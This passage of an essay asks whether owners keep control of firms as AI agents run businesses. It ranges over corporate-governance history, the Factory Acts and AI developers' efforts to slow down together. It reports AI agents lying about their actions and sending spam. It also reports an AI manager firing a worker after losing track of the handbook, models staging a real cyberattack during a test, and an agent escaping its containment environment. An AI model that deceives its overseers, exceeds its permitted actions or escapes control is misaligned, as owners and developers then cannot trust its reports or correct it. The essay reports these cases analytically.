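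Alignment also does less for an individual owner than for humanity as a whole. A pension saver would probably rent her AI system from the company that made it. If only a few companies sold systems that good, they could charge her much of what she gained, and they might know better than a landlord does how much each customer could afford. The money would still go to humans, but they would be the owners of the AI companies.

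## Whether owners keep control of the firms they own

Some writers thought that most shareholders had lost control of their companies to human managers by the 1930s. AI systems would take over from such managers, so what owners stand to lose depends partly on how much control they have now.

### Owners and managers before AI

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means examined who controlled the 200 largest US companies outside banking. They usually treated a block of 20% of the shares as enough for control. If nobody had a block that large, they considered the managers in control, because managers organised the election of directors and could in effect choose their own successors. They classed 44% of the companies, with 58% of the group's combined wealth, as controlled by managers. One was the telephone company AT&T, whose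 largest shareholder owned less than 1% of the shares. Owners with a majority of the shares controlled 11% of the 200 companies. In another 21%, somebody kept control through a legal device such as non-voting shares.

Marx noticed the same split in the joint-stock companies of the 1860s. In the third volume of *Capital*, he wrote that these companies turned the capitalist who ran the business into a manager of other people's money, and the owner into someone who merely supplied it. He didn't think this change relieved the pressure to make the money grow.

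James Burnham, an American philosopher and former Trotskyist, went much further in *The Managerial Revolution* (1941). He thought a ruling class was one that controlled access to the means of production and took a privileged share of what they produced. Managers already had control, and Burnham argued that they would get the income too, because owners who don't run anything can't defend their claim to it for long. He expected managers to rule mainly through state-owned industries and capitalists to disappear. In the US this was wrong. Shareholders are still collecting dividends 85 years later, so people can keep their wealth for a long time without controlling the firms they own, at least where courts enforce their claims.

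The Marxist sociologist Maurice Zeitlin doubted that owners had lost control. In *Corporate Ownership and Control* (1974), he pointed out that Berle and Means had only presumed that managers were in charge at about half of the companies they classed as management-controlled. They had found no large shareholder at these companies, but a rich family can spread its shares among cousins, trusts and holding companies, and may also have a relative on the board of the bank that lends the company money. Zeitlin thought researchers had to trace these connections company by company before they could conclude that the capitalist class no longer existed.

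He also argued that managers who really were independent would still have to pursue profit. This weakens Burnham's claim that managers are the new rulers, since they would have to do what an owner would have done. The pressure to pursue profit helps shareholders who only want dividends, but not an owner who wants the company to do something less profitable, such as keep a factory open in her home town.

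### How shareholders regained ground

Economists treat the conflict between owners and managers as a principal-agent problem. A shareholder (the principal) relies on a manager (the agent) who knows more about the work and has interests of her own. Michael Jensen and William Meckling set out the standard theory in 1976. If a chief executive who owns 1% of a company spends £10 million of its money on a private jet that is worth only £1 million to her, her shares lose £100,000 in value. She gains £900,000 overall, while the other shareholders lose £9.9 million.

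Few of those shareholders have a good reason to stop her. If the company is worth £10 billion, a saver with £5,000 of its shares loses £5 on the jet, and the time it would take to read the accounts is worth more than that.

In the 1980s, hostile takeovers offered a way round this. A company that wasted money tended to have a low share price, so a raider could buy a majority of the shares, dismiss the managers, stop the waste and profit as the price recovered. The threat also affected managers whom no raider approached. Many of them defended themselves with "poison pills", which let the other shareholders buy new shares at a discount if a hostile bidder's stake grew too large.

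Companies also started paying managers more in shares and options. Jensen and Kevin Murphy had calculated in 1990 that a typical US chief executive's wealth changed by only $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. Options made that link much stronger, but they also gave managers a reason to inflate the share price before they sold, as executives at Enron did before it collapsed in 2001.

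Founders can avoid the problem of hired managers by staying in charge. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta through shares that carry extra votes, according to the investment platform Webull. This restores control to one owner but takes it away from the others, who can't dismiss Zuckerberg or hope for a corporate raider to do it.

Index funds have weakened owners' control of firms, because they buy shares in nearly every large company without judging whether it is well run. In *When capital relinquishes ownership* (Social Europe, 2021), the political scientist Bo Rothstein reports that by 2019 such funds held 39% of fund capital on European stock exchanges and almost half in the US. Rothstein calls them "headless" owners because an algorithm decides what they buy, and suggests that employees should govern companies if the owners of capital no longer want to.

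Index funds sometimes use their power as owners, although Rothstein writes that they never do. In 2021, the investment firm Engine No. 1 won three seats on the board of the oil company ExxonMobil with only about 0.02% of its shares, because the biggest index fund managers voted for some of its candidates. But index funds rarely start such campaigns themselves.

### What happened when AI systems ran businesses

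In late 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by having them run businesses, put an AI agent in charge of a vending machine at The Wall Street Journal. The agent started with $1,000 and could place orders of up to $80, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. The journalists talked it into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

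In a much larger experiment, Andon Labs then gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and the goal of making a profit (KTVU, *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). Luna chose the products and set the prices, with results described in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna also interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers, although Fortune (2026) notes that Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. By September, Slashdot was relaying a report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

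In August, the shop's AI manager dismissed a worker for the first time (Perrigo, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, 2026). The worker had been late to 17 of 23 shifts. A human manager would probably have acted sooner, but the employee handbook had dropped out of the AI's working memory (Employment Practices Solutions, *What Happens When AI is in Charge?*, 2026).

Other trials have had mixed results. Andon Labs also gave an agent a lease, a budget and full authority over a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported strong early trade, though that doesn't mean the café made a profit. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent got $350, a phone app with 61 users and 24 hours to grow the business. It gained five users but no revenue, and its balance fell to $250.50. Bottleneck Labs puts the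 loss at $447 and says the agent also lied and sent spam.

The largest of these comparisons ended in December 2026. Three AI models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours without human help. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required the businesses to deliver within a day (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses lost money (Andon Labs, *Make Me a Million-Bench*).

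| Model | Sales, all five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $256 |

Most human-run businesses would also lose money in their first three days, so these losses are weak evidence of how AI would do over a year. The trials are even weaker evidence of whether owners could take back control from a successful AI manager, because Andon Labs could have closed its shop whenever it liked, and no rival shop was winning customers by trusting its AI more. The difficulty Kulveit and colleagues describe begins when the AI manages better than people do, because owners then lose money by interfering.

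Executives at much larger companies say they are willing to rely on AI. In 2025, the software company SAP surveyed more than 300 senior executives at large US companies. Of these, 44% said they would override a decision they had already planned based on AI output, and 38% said they would trust AI to make business decisions on their behalf. SAP sells AI software, and executives can say this in a survey without acting on it, so the figures are better evidence of attitudes than of how much companies have delegated.

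### What an owner can do about an AI manager

Shareholders, or the directors who act for them, can dismiss human managers, adjust their pay, sue them, compare them with rivals and judge their work. Each of these powers changes when the manager is an AI system.

An AI manager may be easier to dismiss than a human one, but the board would still need a replacement. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, employees revolted and investors put pressure on the directors. Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). Employees would probably not threaten to resign on behalf of an AI manager, especially if AI did their jobs too. But at the furniture company, the replacement could only be another AI system, and a newer version from the same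 supplier would be an upgrade rather than a change of management.

Pay affects people because they want money for things outside work. An AI system has no use for a private jet, so its owners might well save the £10 million, an advantage over human managers. But they couldn't use a bonus to change what it tries to do. That depends on its instructions, which the owners can write, and its training, which the supplier usually controls. Instructions can go wrong in much the same way as bonuses. When Bottleneck Labs told its agent to grow the business as much as possible, immediately, the agent sent spam.

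Directors fear lawsuits because they could lose their savings or reputations, but an AI system has neither. The Delaware scheme would allow an AI system to run a legal entity that shareholders could sue, but the shareholders would own that entity and so would bear any damages themselves. They would do better to sue the directors who approved the system or the company that supplied it, though the directors might answer that they had followed the best advice available, and the supplier's contract might limit its liability. The threat of such a lawsuit would still give directors a reason to choose a system carefully, but it would have little effect on the system once they had chosen it.

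Competition between managers could become stronger if AI systems ran firms. A board can't hire three chief executives to see how each would handle the same factory closure, but it could ask three AI systems in an afternoon. Switching systems might also cost less than recruiting a new executive. This helps owners only if the systems differ enough to give different answers. If every supplier built on the same few models, their systems could make the same mistakes, and a raider who bought a badly run company might replace its system with one that had the same faults.

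The ability to judge the manager's work matters most, because an owner who can't recognise bad management won't know when to use her other powers. AI makes this easier in one way, since an owner could keep a record of everything her AI manager wrote, which few human managers would tolerate. But the record may be too long for her to read. Bottleneck Labs' agent used its software tools 1,129 times in a single day to run an app with about 60 users. Reviewing each use for one minute would take almost 19 hours. The owner could ask another AI system to check the records, but she would then have to decide whether to trust that system.

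She would also have to consider that some of the manager's reports might be false. An AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists false statements by Luna about what it did in the shop. Developers can test a model and monitor much of what it does, but they can't yet reliably verify why it acts as it does or how it will behave in situations they haven't tested.

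Owners can check profits more easily than a manager's reasons, but profits can be misleading too. An owner who looked only at the losses in the December trial would have chosen GPT-6.2 Astra, which sold nothing and lost the least partly because it spent so little. Claude lost more than twice as much but found 11 customers. An owner who rewarded the smallest loss would encourage her managers to do nothing, and three days of accounts can't show which model would have built the better business.

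### Could owners still redirect their AI?

Millidge's fifth argument is that owners have little control over their companies even now. Managers spend all day on one business, while an investor with shares in hundreds has little reason to study any of them. Much of what matters inside a company, such as which people work well together, never reaches investors in a form they could use. In practice, investors can mostly just prevent the worst abuses.

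Millidge expects AI to make this much worse. AI managers could be faster and better informed than the people overseeing them, could coordinate more easily with one another, and would be working in new industries that investors barely understood. Owners might therefore lose any realistic chance of regaining control long before leakage had taken much of their wealth. Burnham also expected owners to lose control first and income later.

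A reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* argued in a comment on the paper that owners of capital will keep control, because they will still be people who know what their AI systems are doing and can give them different work. The reader added that shareholders already get most of the benefit from companies they don't manage, and are happy to keep buying shares. In the reader's view, owners could probably spend their gains on art, or on filling the world with happy lizards, if they wanted to.

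One of the paper's authors answered that owners are not well informed even today. The author had very little idea what the companies in their own portfolio were doing, and suspected that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in their own companies. The author wasn't sure whether AI would be easier to oversee than people or would work too fast and on too large a scale. Competition seemed to the author to be the bigger problem, because closing one department won't end a harmful practice that every rival has adopted.

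Part of this disagreement is about two different kinds of power, spending the income from a firm and controlling what the firm does. A shareholder in a mining company may be able to build a museum with the dividends but not to make the mine any cleaner.

The reader's argument also requires that developers can prevent serious lying and tampering with measurements, that no powerful society gives AI systems strong property rights before they are well aligned, and that countries avoid a situation in which all-out war looks worthwhile. The reader tentatively put the chance that AI capable of replacing people would scheme against them at 20%, and the chance of serious lying even without scheming at 10%. Together, these estimates give the first condition roughly a 28% chance of failing, which is high for something the owners' position depends on.

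If the conditions hold, some owners will have much more power to redirect AI than others. A founder with most of the votes could quickly change her AI manager's instructions, and might control the company more closely than she could through human executives. A pension saver couldn't change an AI manager's instructions, but she has no say over human managers either.

### Who has the votes at the AI developers

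A company that relies on an AI manager also relies on whoever trains it, so control of the leading AI developers affects the owners of other companies. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the power to choose directors depends little on how much anyone has invested.

Anthropic's founders hold a special share that gives them just over half of the general vote but lets them choose only three of the seven directors. According to Stokel-Walker, the other four are appointed by a trust whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. The current trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, according to Lichtenberg. But the founders helped select the first trustees, and Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

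Anthropic's directors also have duties to people other than shareholders. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors could therefore turn down a profitable project without necessarily failing in their duty, which makes it harder for an investor to complain.

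OpenAI's investors have even less say over who sits on its board. When the company restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the shares, a charity called the OpenAI Foundation held 26%, and employees and other investors held the rest. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, only the foundation can appoint directors. This right comes from a special share, and Bracy's *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) warns investors that the foundation could therefore sell its whole 26% and still choose the board. The foundation can also dismiss directors, but the campaign group Not For Private Gain points out that this right is not exclusive.

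Voting control of a firm doesn't determine who makes each decision. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. A committee of the foundation can halt the release, but most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it would be hard for them not to be "dazzled" by the possible profits. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier had not seen any explicit rule requiring Anthropic's management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

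These arrangements may be good for safety, since investors impatient for profit can't easily replace a cautious board. But for a shareholder in the furniture company, they add more people she can't influence. If she wanted the company's AI manager to give more weight to the town around the factory, she would first have to persuade her directors. If new instructions weren't enough, the directors would have to persuade the AI's supplier, whose own shareholders can't tell it what to do.

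## Whether owners and governments can agree to limit competition

An AI developer that wanted to move more slowly would still have rivals that didn't. Marx's workshop owners had the same problem, because each had to keep up with the others. If competition takes decisions away from owners, they could in principle regain control by agreeing to compete less, or by asking a government to limit competition. Some of Britain's best-known manufacturers asked their government to do this in 1863.

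### The potters' petition

In early 1863, 26 firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for "some legislative enactment" to restrict child labour. They deplored the evils of the trade but wrote that "it would not be possible to prevent them by any scheme of agreement" among manufacturers. Marx quotes the petition in a footnote to *Capital* as evidence that long hours did not depend on whether individual owners were kind or cruel. In 1864, Parliament extended the Factory Acts, which already limited working hours in textile mills, to the potteries.

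The same footnote describes an agreement among cotton manufacturers in Blackburn. The price of raw cotton had risen, so they all promised to run their mills for shorter hours until about the end of November 1871. The richer firms, which both spun and wove, used the drop in output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small employers then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised to help pay for the campaign.

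### Two potteries

A simple game shows why the potters might have wanted a law but not acted without one. Suppose two potteries sell to the same shops. The table shows how one pottery's yearly profit depends on how long the children work in each.

| This pottery's hours | Profit if the rival's hours are short | Profit if the rival's hours are long |
|---|---|---|
| Short | £900 | £300 |
| Long | £1,500 | £1,000 |

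An owner who cares only about money will choose long hours whatever her rival does. If her rival works short hours, she earns £1,500 by working long hours and £900 by working short ones. If her rival works long hours, she earns £1,000 by working long hours and £300 by working short ones. She will also oppose a law limiting hours, because she earns £1,000 when both potteries work long hours and would earn £900 if both worked short ones.

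Now suppose each owner would give up £200 a year to spare the children in her own pottery from long hours. Short hours are then worth £1,100 to each owner if both adopt them, but only £500 to an owner who adopts them alone. Each owner still does better with long hours, whatever the other chooses, so both choose long hours and end up with £1,000 each, although both would prefer £1,100. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A law that makes both owners shorten their hours gives them the outcome they both prefer.

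An inspector visiting the potteries would see children working long hours in either case. The cases differ in how much the owners would give up, which determines what could change their behaviour.

| What each owner would give up for the children | What she does without a law | Her view of a law |
|---|---|---|
| Less than £100 | Long hours | Against |
| £100 to £600 | Long hours | For |
| £600 to £700 | Short hours if her rival does the same | For |
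| More than £700 | Short hours whatever her rival does | For |

Owners who would give up £650 only need to trust each other to keep their word. The Staffordshire potters acted more like owners who would give up £200, since they thought no agreement would hold.

A promise might hold even between those owners if they expected to compete for many years. Each could keep her hours short as long as the other did, and return to long hours for good if the other cheated. Cheating would gain an owner £400 in the first year and cost her £100 in every later year. It wouldn't be worth it if she valued £1 a year from now at 80p or more today.

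The threat to retaliate works only if each owner can see what the other is doing and cheating brings no lasting advantage. In Blackburn, the small employers could have gone back to full hours, but that would not have made the richer firms smaller. The threat also works less well among 26 firms than between two, because going back to long hours to punish one cheat would also hurt the 24 owners who had kept their promise.

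### How the Factory Acts bound every mill

Between 1802 and 1833, Parliament passed five laws on factory work but provided no money to enforce them, and owners ignored them. The 1833 Act provided for inspectors and eventually limited work in cotton, wool, flax and silk mills to eight hours a day for children under 13 and twelve for those aged 13 to 18. If rivals also obeyed the law, an owner who wanted to shorten children's hours could do so without losing business to a mill that worked them for fifteen.

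Many rivals did not comply with the Act. It allowed mills to employ young people at any time within a fifteen-hour day, so owners moved them in and out in constantly changing shifts until no inspector could tell how long any of them had worked.

Owners also influenced the courts. In Stockport, a cotton spinner named Eskrigge proposed a shift system that the local inspector rejected. A few months later, another spinner was tried for introducing the same system. Eskrigge sat as a magistrate at the trial, acquitted him, and then adopted the system in his own mill. Owners who obeyed the law complained to Parliament about the "immoral competition" of those who broke it. Their complaints are better evidence that competition compelled owners than their regrets would be, because they wanted enforcement that would also have caught them if they cheated.

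A law of 1850 ended these shift systems by allowing women and young people to work only between 6 in the morning and 6 in the evening. In return, workers had to accept an extra half hour on weekdays, which made the limit on hours slightly weaker even though Saturdays became shorter. But the limit was now much easier to check, because an inspector who found a girl at her loom at 7 in the evening no longer needed to know when she had started.

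Inspectors still struggled to catch owners who cheated by a few minutes at a time. One inspector calculated that by starting a little early, finishing a little late and shortening meal breaks, an owner could gain 5 hours and 40 minutes a week, or about 27 extra working days a year. Fines were often smaller than the profit from breaking the law. In the game, an owner who would give up £200 for the children still gains £400 by cheating while her rival obeys. If inspectors caught one cheat in ten, the fine would have to exceed £4,000 to deter her.

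Workers campaigned for decades to get these laws, which owners' requests alone did not secure. The Ten Hours Act of 1847 passed despite fierce opposition from manufacturers. Tory landowners, who were angry that the manufacturers had just persuaded Parliament to end tariffs on imported corn, helped it pass. By the time the potters petitioned sixteen years later, the textile industry had grown rapidly under the law, and mill owners who had fought it were pointing out how much better their factories were than unregulated ones.

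Besides wanting to protect children, the potters may have expected to profit from a limit on hours. All 26 firms had large potteries, and smaller competitors might have found the limit harder to bear. The economist Howard Marvel argued in 1977 that the 1833 Act had put water-powered textile mills at a similar disadvantage, because they needed to work long hours after a drought, while the larger steam-powered mills could run steadily.

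### The AI developers try to slow down

Anthropic's original safety policy, adopted in 2023, applied whatever its rivals did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes it as a commitment to pause development and release if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, explaining that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that such promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

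An AI developer has a stronger argument against acting alone than a pottery owner does. A pottery owner who shortened her hours alone would at least spare the children working for her until she went out of business. If Anthropic paused alone and a rival built an equally dangerous model a few months later, the pause might protect nobody. Even a developer that cared very little about profit could therefore refuse to pause alone.

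Competition was only part of Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic (2026) also found that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and thought that the political climate had turned against regulation. It added that one company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards, such as protection against the best-equipped state hackers, which researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, consider impossible at present. Even without competitors, Anthropic would still face ambiguous tests and skilled hackers.

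The new policy has one list of safety measures that Anthropic plans to carry out whatever others do and another that it recommends for the whole industry. A potter who would give up £650 might write a similar policy, with short hours on the second list, but so might an owner who cared only about money and wanted to look as if she cared about the children.

OpenAI did pause alone six months later. In July, its models had carried out a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, during a test. There were also signs that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the newest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well. The Chinese business journalist Liu (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that this pause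 lasted two weeks and that the largest planned training run stayed on hold afterwards.

Developers then began to discuss slowing down together. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. The same month, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, and warned that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom. Altman and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, responded favourably.

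On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also defends competition as a way to drive progress, give people choice and help prevent a concentration of power. Altman and Brockman therefore want to limit AI's capabilities but let developers compete in other ways, much as the Factory Acts restricted hours but let mills compete on price.

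Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the developers named no initial limit, nobody to check compliance and no penalty for violations. Parliament's five early factory laws at least specified what owners had to do. The developers could still supply these details, and because there are so few of them, they might keep a promise more easily than hundreds of mill owners would. But a developer that secretly exceeded a limit might gain a lead the others could never close, and they couldn't then punish it by going back to full speed.

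### Choosing something to measure

Like the 1850 law, an agreement needs a measure that rivals can check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one word at a time and gives each correct next word a probability p. Its loss is the average of −ln p, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. Better models have lower perplexity, so developers would agree not to go below a set value.

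*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's scores even though they gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's scores and offering to work on shared measures. Both companies released information their rivals could use before any agreement existed.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also warned that perplexity would make a poor limit by itself because it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, in which it learns to write software or solve scientific problems. A developer could respect the limit on pretraining and use the computing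 power it saved for more reinforcement learning, much as mill owners respected the limit on each child's hours and rearranged the shifts.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of abilities rose 52% as fast as they did for the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers so directly to the leading developers' private models, but if it did, a cap on perplexity would cut the speed of progress by at most about half. The cut might be smaller, because developers who couldn't improve pretraining would try harder to improve everything else.

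Halving the speed of progress could still be useful. If researchers needed four years to learn how to monitor a new kind of model that would otherwise arrive in two, it would give them just enough time. But a developer that found a better method of reinforcement learning could pull ahead without breaking the agreement, and its rivals would have to copy the method. Owners who had agreed to limit one form of competition would then compete harder over training methods.

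### Compulsion or the wish for profit

An owner who says that competition forces her to do something profitable might be telling the truth or making an excuse. Marx's potters would run the same long shifts as greedy ones, but only Marx's potters would want a law limiting hours. An AI developer's support for regulation therefore looks like good evidence that it would slow down if it could.

A firm's support for a law is weaker evidence when the law would help the firm. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A slower race might protect its lead. OpenAI was behind, with revenue of $6.7 billion in the three months to June compared with more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic. But a company that is behind may also want everyone to slow down while it catches up. Self-interest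 could therefore explain both companies' support for limits, though it may not have been the real reason.

Observers would learn more from support for a specific limit. Suppose the developers proposed a minimum perplexity that OpenAI would reach in March and Anthropic in September. OpenAI would have to stop improving its models in the first stage of training six months before its main rival. If it still supported the limit, it would probably be worried about more than its position in the race. Altman and Brockman risk much less by supporting a limit without a number.

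OpenAI's pauses offer better evidence because the company acted before rivals had agreed to do the same. Altman and Brockman say that it stopped training and testing its most capable models again in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment meant to contain it. Its other safety measures also use resources. Liu reports an estimate that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. A rival that skipped monitoring could use that computing power for something else.

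These costs show that competition left OpenAI some freedom to slow down, at least for a few weeks, but not how much. OpenAI kept selling its existing models during the August pause, and Altman still expected to release a new one soon. Liu also writes that some observers suspect developers could use safety to excuse a disappointing training run, since nobody outside the company could tell the difference.

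Marx's potter or weaver can test whether competition really compels him by refusing to keep up with his rivals and seeing what happens to his finances. No leading AI developer has yet paused long enough to test this. If one stopped for a year and lost most of its customers and researchers, the others could reasonably say they had no choice but to keep going. Their case would look much weaker if the company lost only a little money and stayed in business. Anthropic's founders are unusually well placed to try, because ordinary shareholders can't outvote them on most matters. But they would still need to pay for computers, and investors might refuse to lend to a company that was falling behind.

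Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments in February, and expect it to make some effort on safety but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. Such behavior would be consistent with a company that only wanted profit, or with one that thought an expensive pause was useless unless others joined in.

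Employees can provide another kind of evidence, since they know more than outsiders and gain less than founders from a successful launch. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many staff no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

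The report shows that people can keep building something they think is dangerous, perhaps because of competition, high pay, curiosity or the hope of making it safer from the inside. The companies' next actions will be more informative. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Keeping them internal would do little to slow the race if the companies used them to develop stronger models, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

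Employees could also change companies' incentives, as mill workers did. If enough researchers at every leading company refused to train a model past a certain limit, no company could gain by breaking an agreement. The researchers would have to act before AI could do their jobs.

### Why a government might act against owners

A law can solve the potters' problem only if a government is willing to pass it. Some Marxists were puzzled that Parliament had restricted factory hours, because Marx described it as ruled by capitalists and landlords. In "The Ruling Class Does Not Rule" (1977), the American sociologist Fred Block explained how a government could protect capitalism without capitalists running it.

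Block separates owners, who spend their time trying to make money, from what he calls state managers, the politicians and officials who run the government. Owners are mostly too busy with their own firms to work out what capitalism as a whole needs. State managers want to keep their jobs, and for that they need a growing economy. If business owners lose confidence and stop investing, unemployment rises, tax revenue falls and voters blame the government. Owners don't have to plan this or even talk to one another, because each decides separately whether to invest.

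Governments therefore tend to avoid policies that would frighten investors, but Block thinks they will sometimes adopt such policies anyway. Workers may make so much trouble that refusing their demands looks more dangerous than upsetting their employers. Owners' confidence also matters less during a war, when the government's own orders keep factories busy, or in a depression, when investment has already collapsed. Reforms that owners fought often help them later, because state managers try to make the reforms compatible with growth.

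This fits the Factory Acts well. Campaigning workers pushed Parliament to act, and manufacturers predicted ruin but were praising the results a generation later. It also explains why the potters could ask the government for a limit they couldn't arrange themselves. State managers could impose it on all of them, and had less reason than any individual potter to worry about which firm would gain.

AI could strengthen the part of Block's argument that favours owners. A government that loses tax revenue from wages becomes more dependent on the companies that replace the workers, and if a handful of developers account for much of the country's investment, they could put pressure on it much more easily than thousands of mill owners could. But individual shareholders can take little reassurance from Block's theory, because the government would respond to total investment, and a pension saver who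 sold her shares in protest would own too few to affect that total.

### Rivalry between governments

State managers also face competition from other states. In "Anarchy as Architect" (2024), Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that this competition influences states' internal institutions. A state whose institutions make poor use of the technology of its time risks losing wars, territory or influence to a state that uses it well. Its leaders may then copy the rival's institutions, even if those institutions are worse for its people. This pressure is strongest when states feel threatened, and weaker when they have secure borders or a comfortable lead.

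Two governments that distrust each other can face the same problem as the two potteries. Both might prefer slower AI development, but each could fear that the other would use a pause to get ahead. Neither can pass a law that binds the other. They could sign a treaty, but no court could compel them to keep it, and they would need a way to check each other's data centres.

British manufacturers made a similar argument about foreign competition, telling factory inspectors that evading the ten-hour limit was the only way to preserve Britain's industrial supremacy. But in 1855 an inspector reported that Prussian factory workers worked at least ten hours a week more than English ones, and Marx still treated English cotton as the model industry. Britain could limit hours alone because it was far ahead and tired workers are not very productive.

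Companies and governments could lose more by holding back in an AI race than in the cotton trade. A more capable AI system can help develop the next one, whereas ten extra hours at a loom in Prussia didn't help anyone build a better loom. AI may also be useful in war, which gives governments more to worry about than lost sales. But a government can exaggerate a foreign threat as easily as a manufacturer can, and voters are even less able to check the government's claims.

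### The White House Accord

The United States made its own attempt at shared rules on 29 September 2026, when developers and President Donald Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *What's In A Name?*). In December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

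The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before anyone has settled the minimum standards. This could be sensible, since they will need time to learn how the companies operate. But if the companies choose, pay and can dismiss the auditors, the auditors will have a reason to be lenient. The inspectors of the 1830s reported to the government and could take a mill owner to court, although the magistrates might be the owner's friends.

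Block's theory explains much of the accord's form. A president who needs investment has good reason to choose voluntary promises over binding limits, especially when AI spending supports so much of the economy. The accord brings the leading companies together, asks them for measures they can afford, and lets the government show that it has acted. Block would expect stricter rules if public anger grew, or if an accident made doing nothing look riskier than upsetting investors.

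Trump's own explanation sounds more like the argument of MacInnes and colleagues. In early November, he said, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the US far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). Taken literally, this leaves some room to slow down, because a country that is ahead could give up part of its lead without falling far behind, as Britain did when it limited factory hours. A few weeks later, though, Trump told foreign leaders that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

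The accord can't show which pressure matters more, because hiring an auditor neither frightens investors nor helps China. The government's response to other policies would be better evidence. A heavy tax on AI companies' dividends would upset investors but need not slow research, so rejecting it would support Block's explanation. An agreement to delay the next generation of models might suit investors tired of paying for ever-larger data centres, but it could let China catch up. If the government accepted the tax but rejected the delay, rivalry between states would be the better explanation.

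Together, the two theories suggest that owners could lose control to their government while the competition over AI continues. Block thinks governments depend less on business confidence during a war, so a government that saw AI as a military contest might feel free to overrule the developers' shareholders. But it would have little reason to slow down, because its officials would be under pressure to hand decisions to AI faster than a rival government did.

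### What limits would do for other owners

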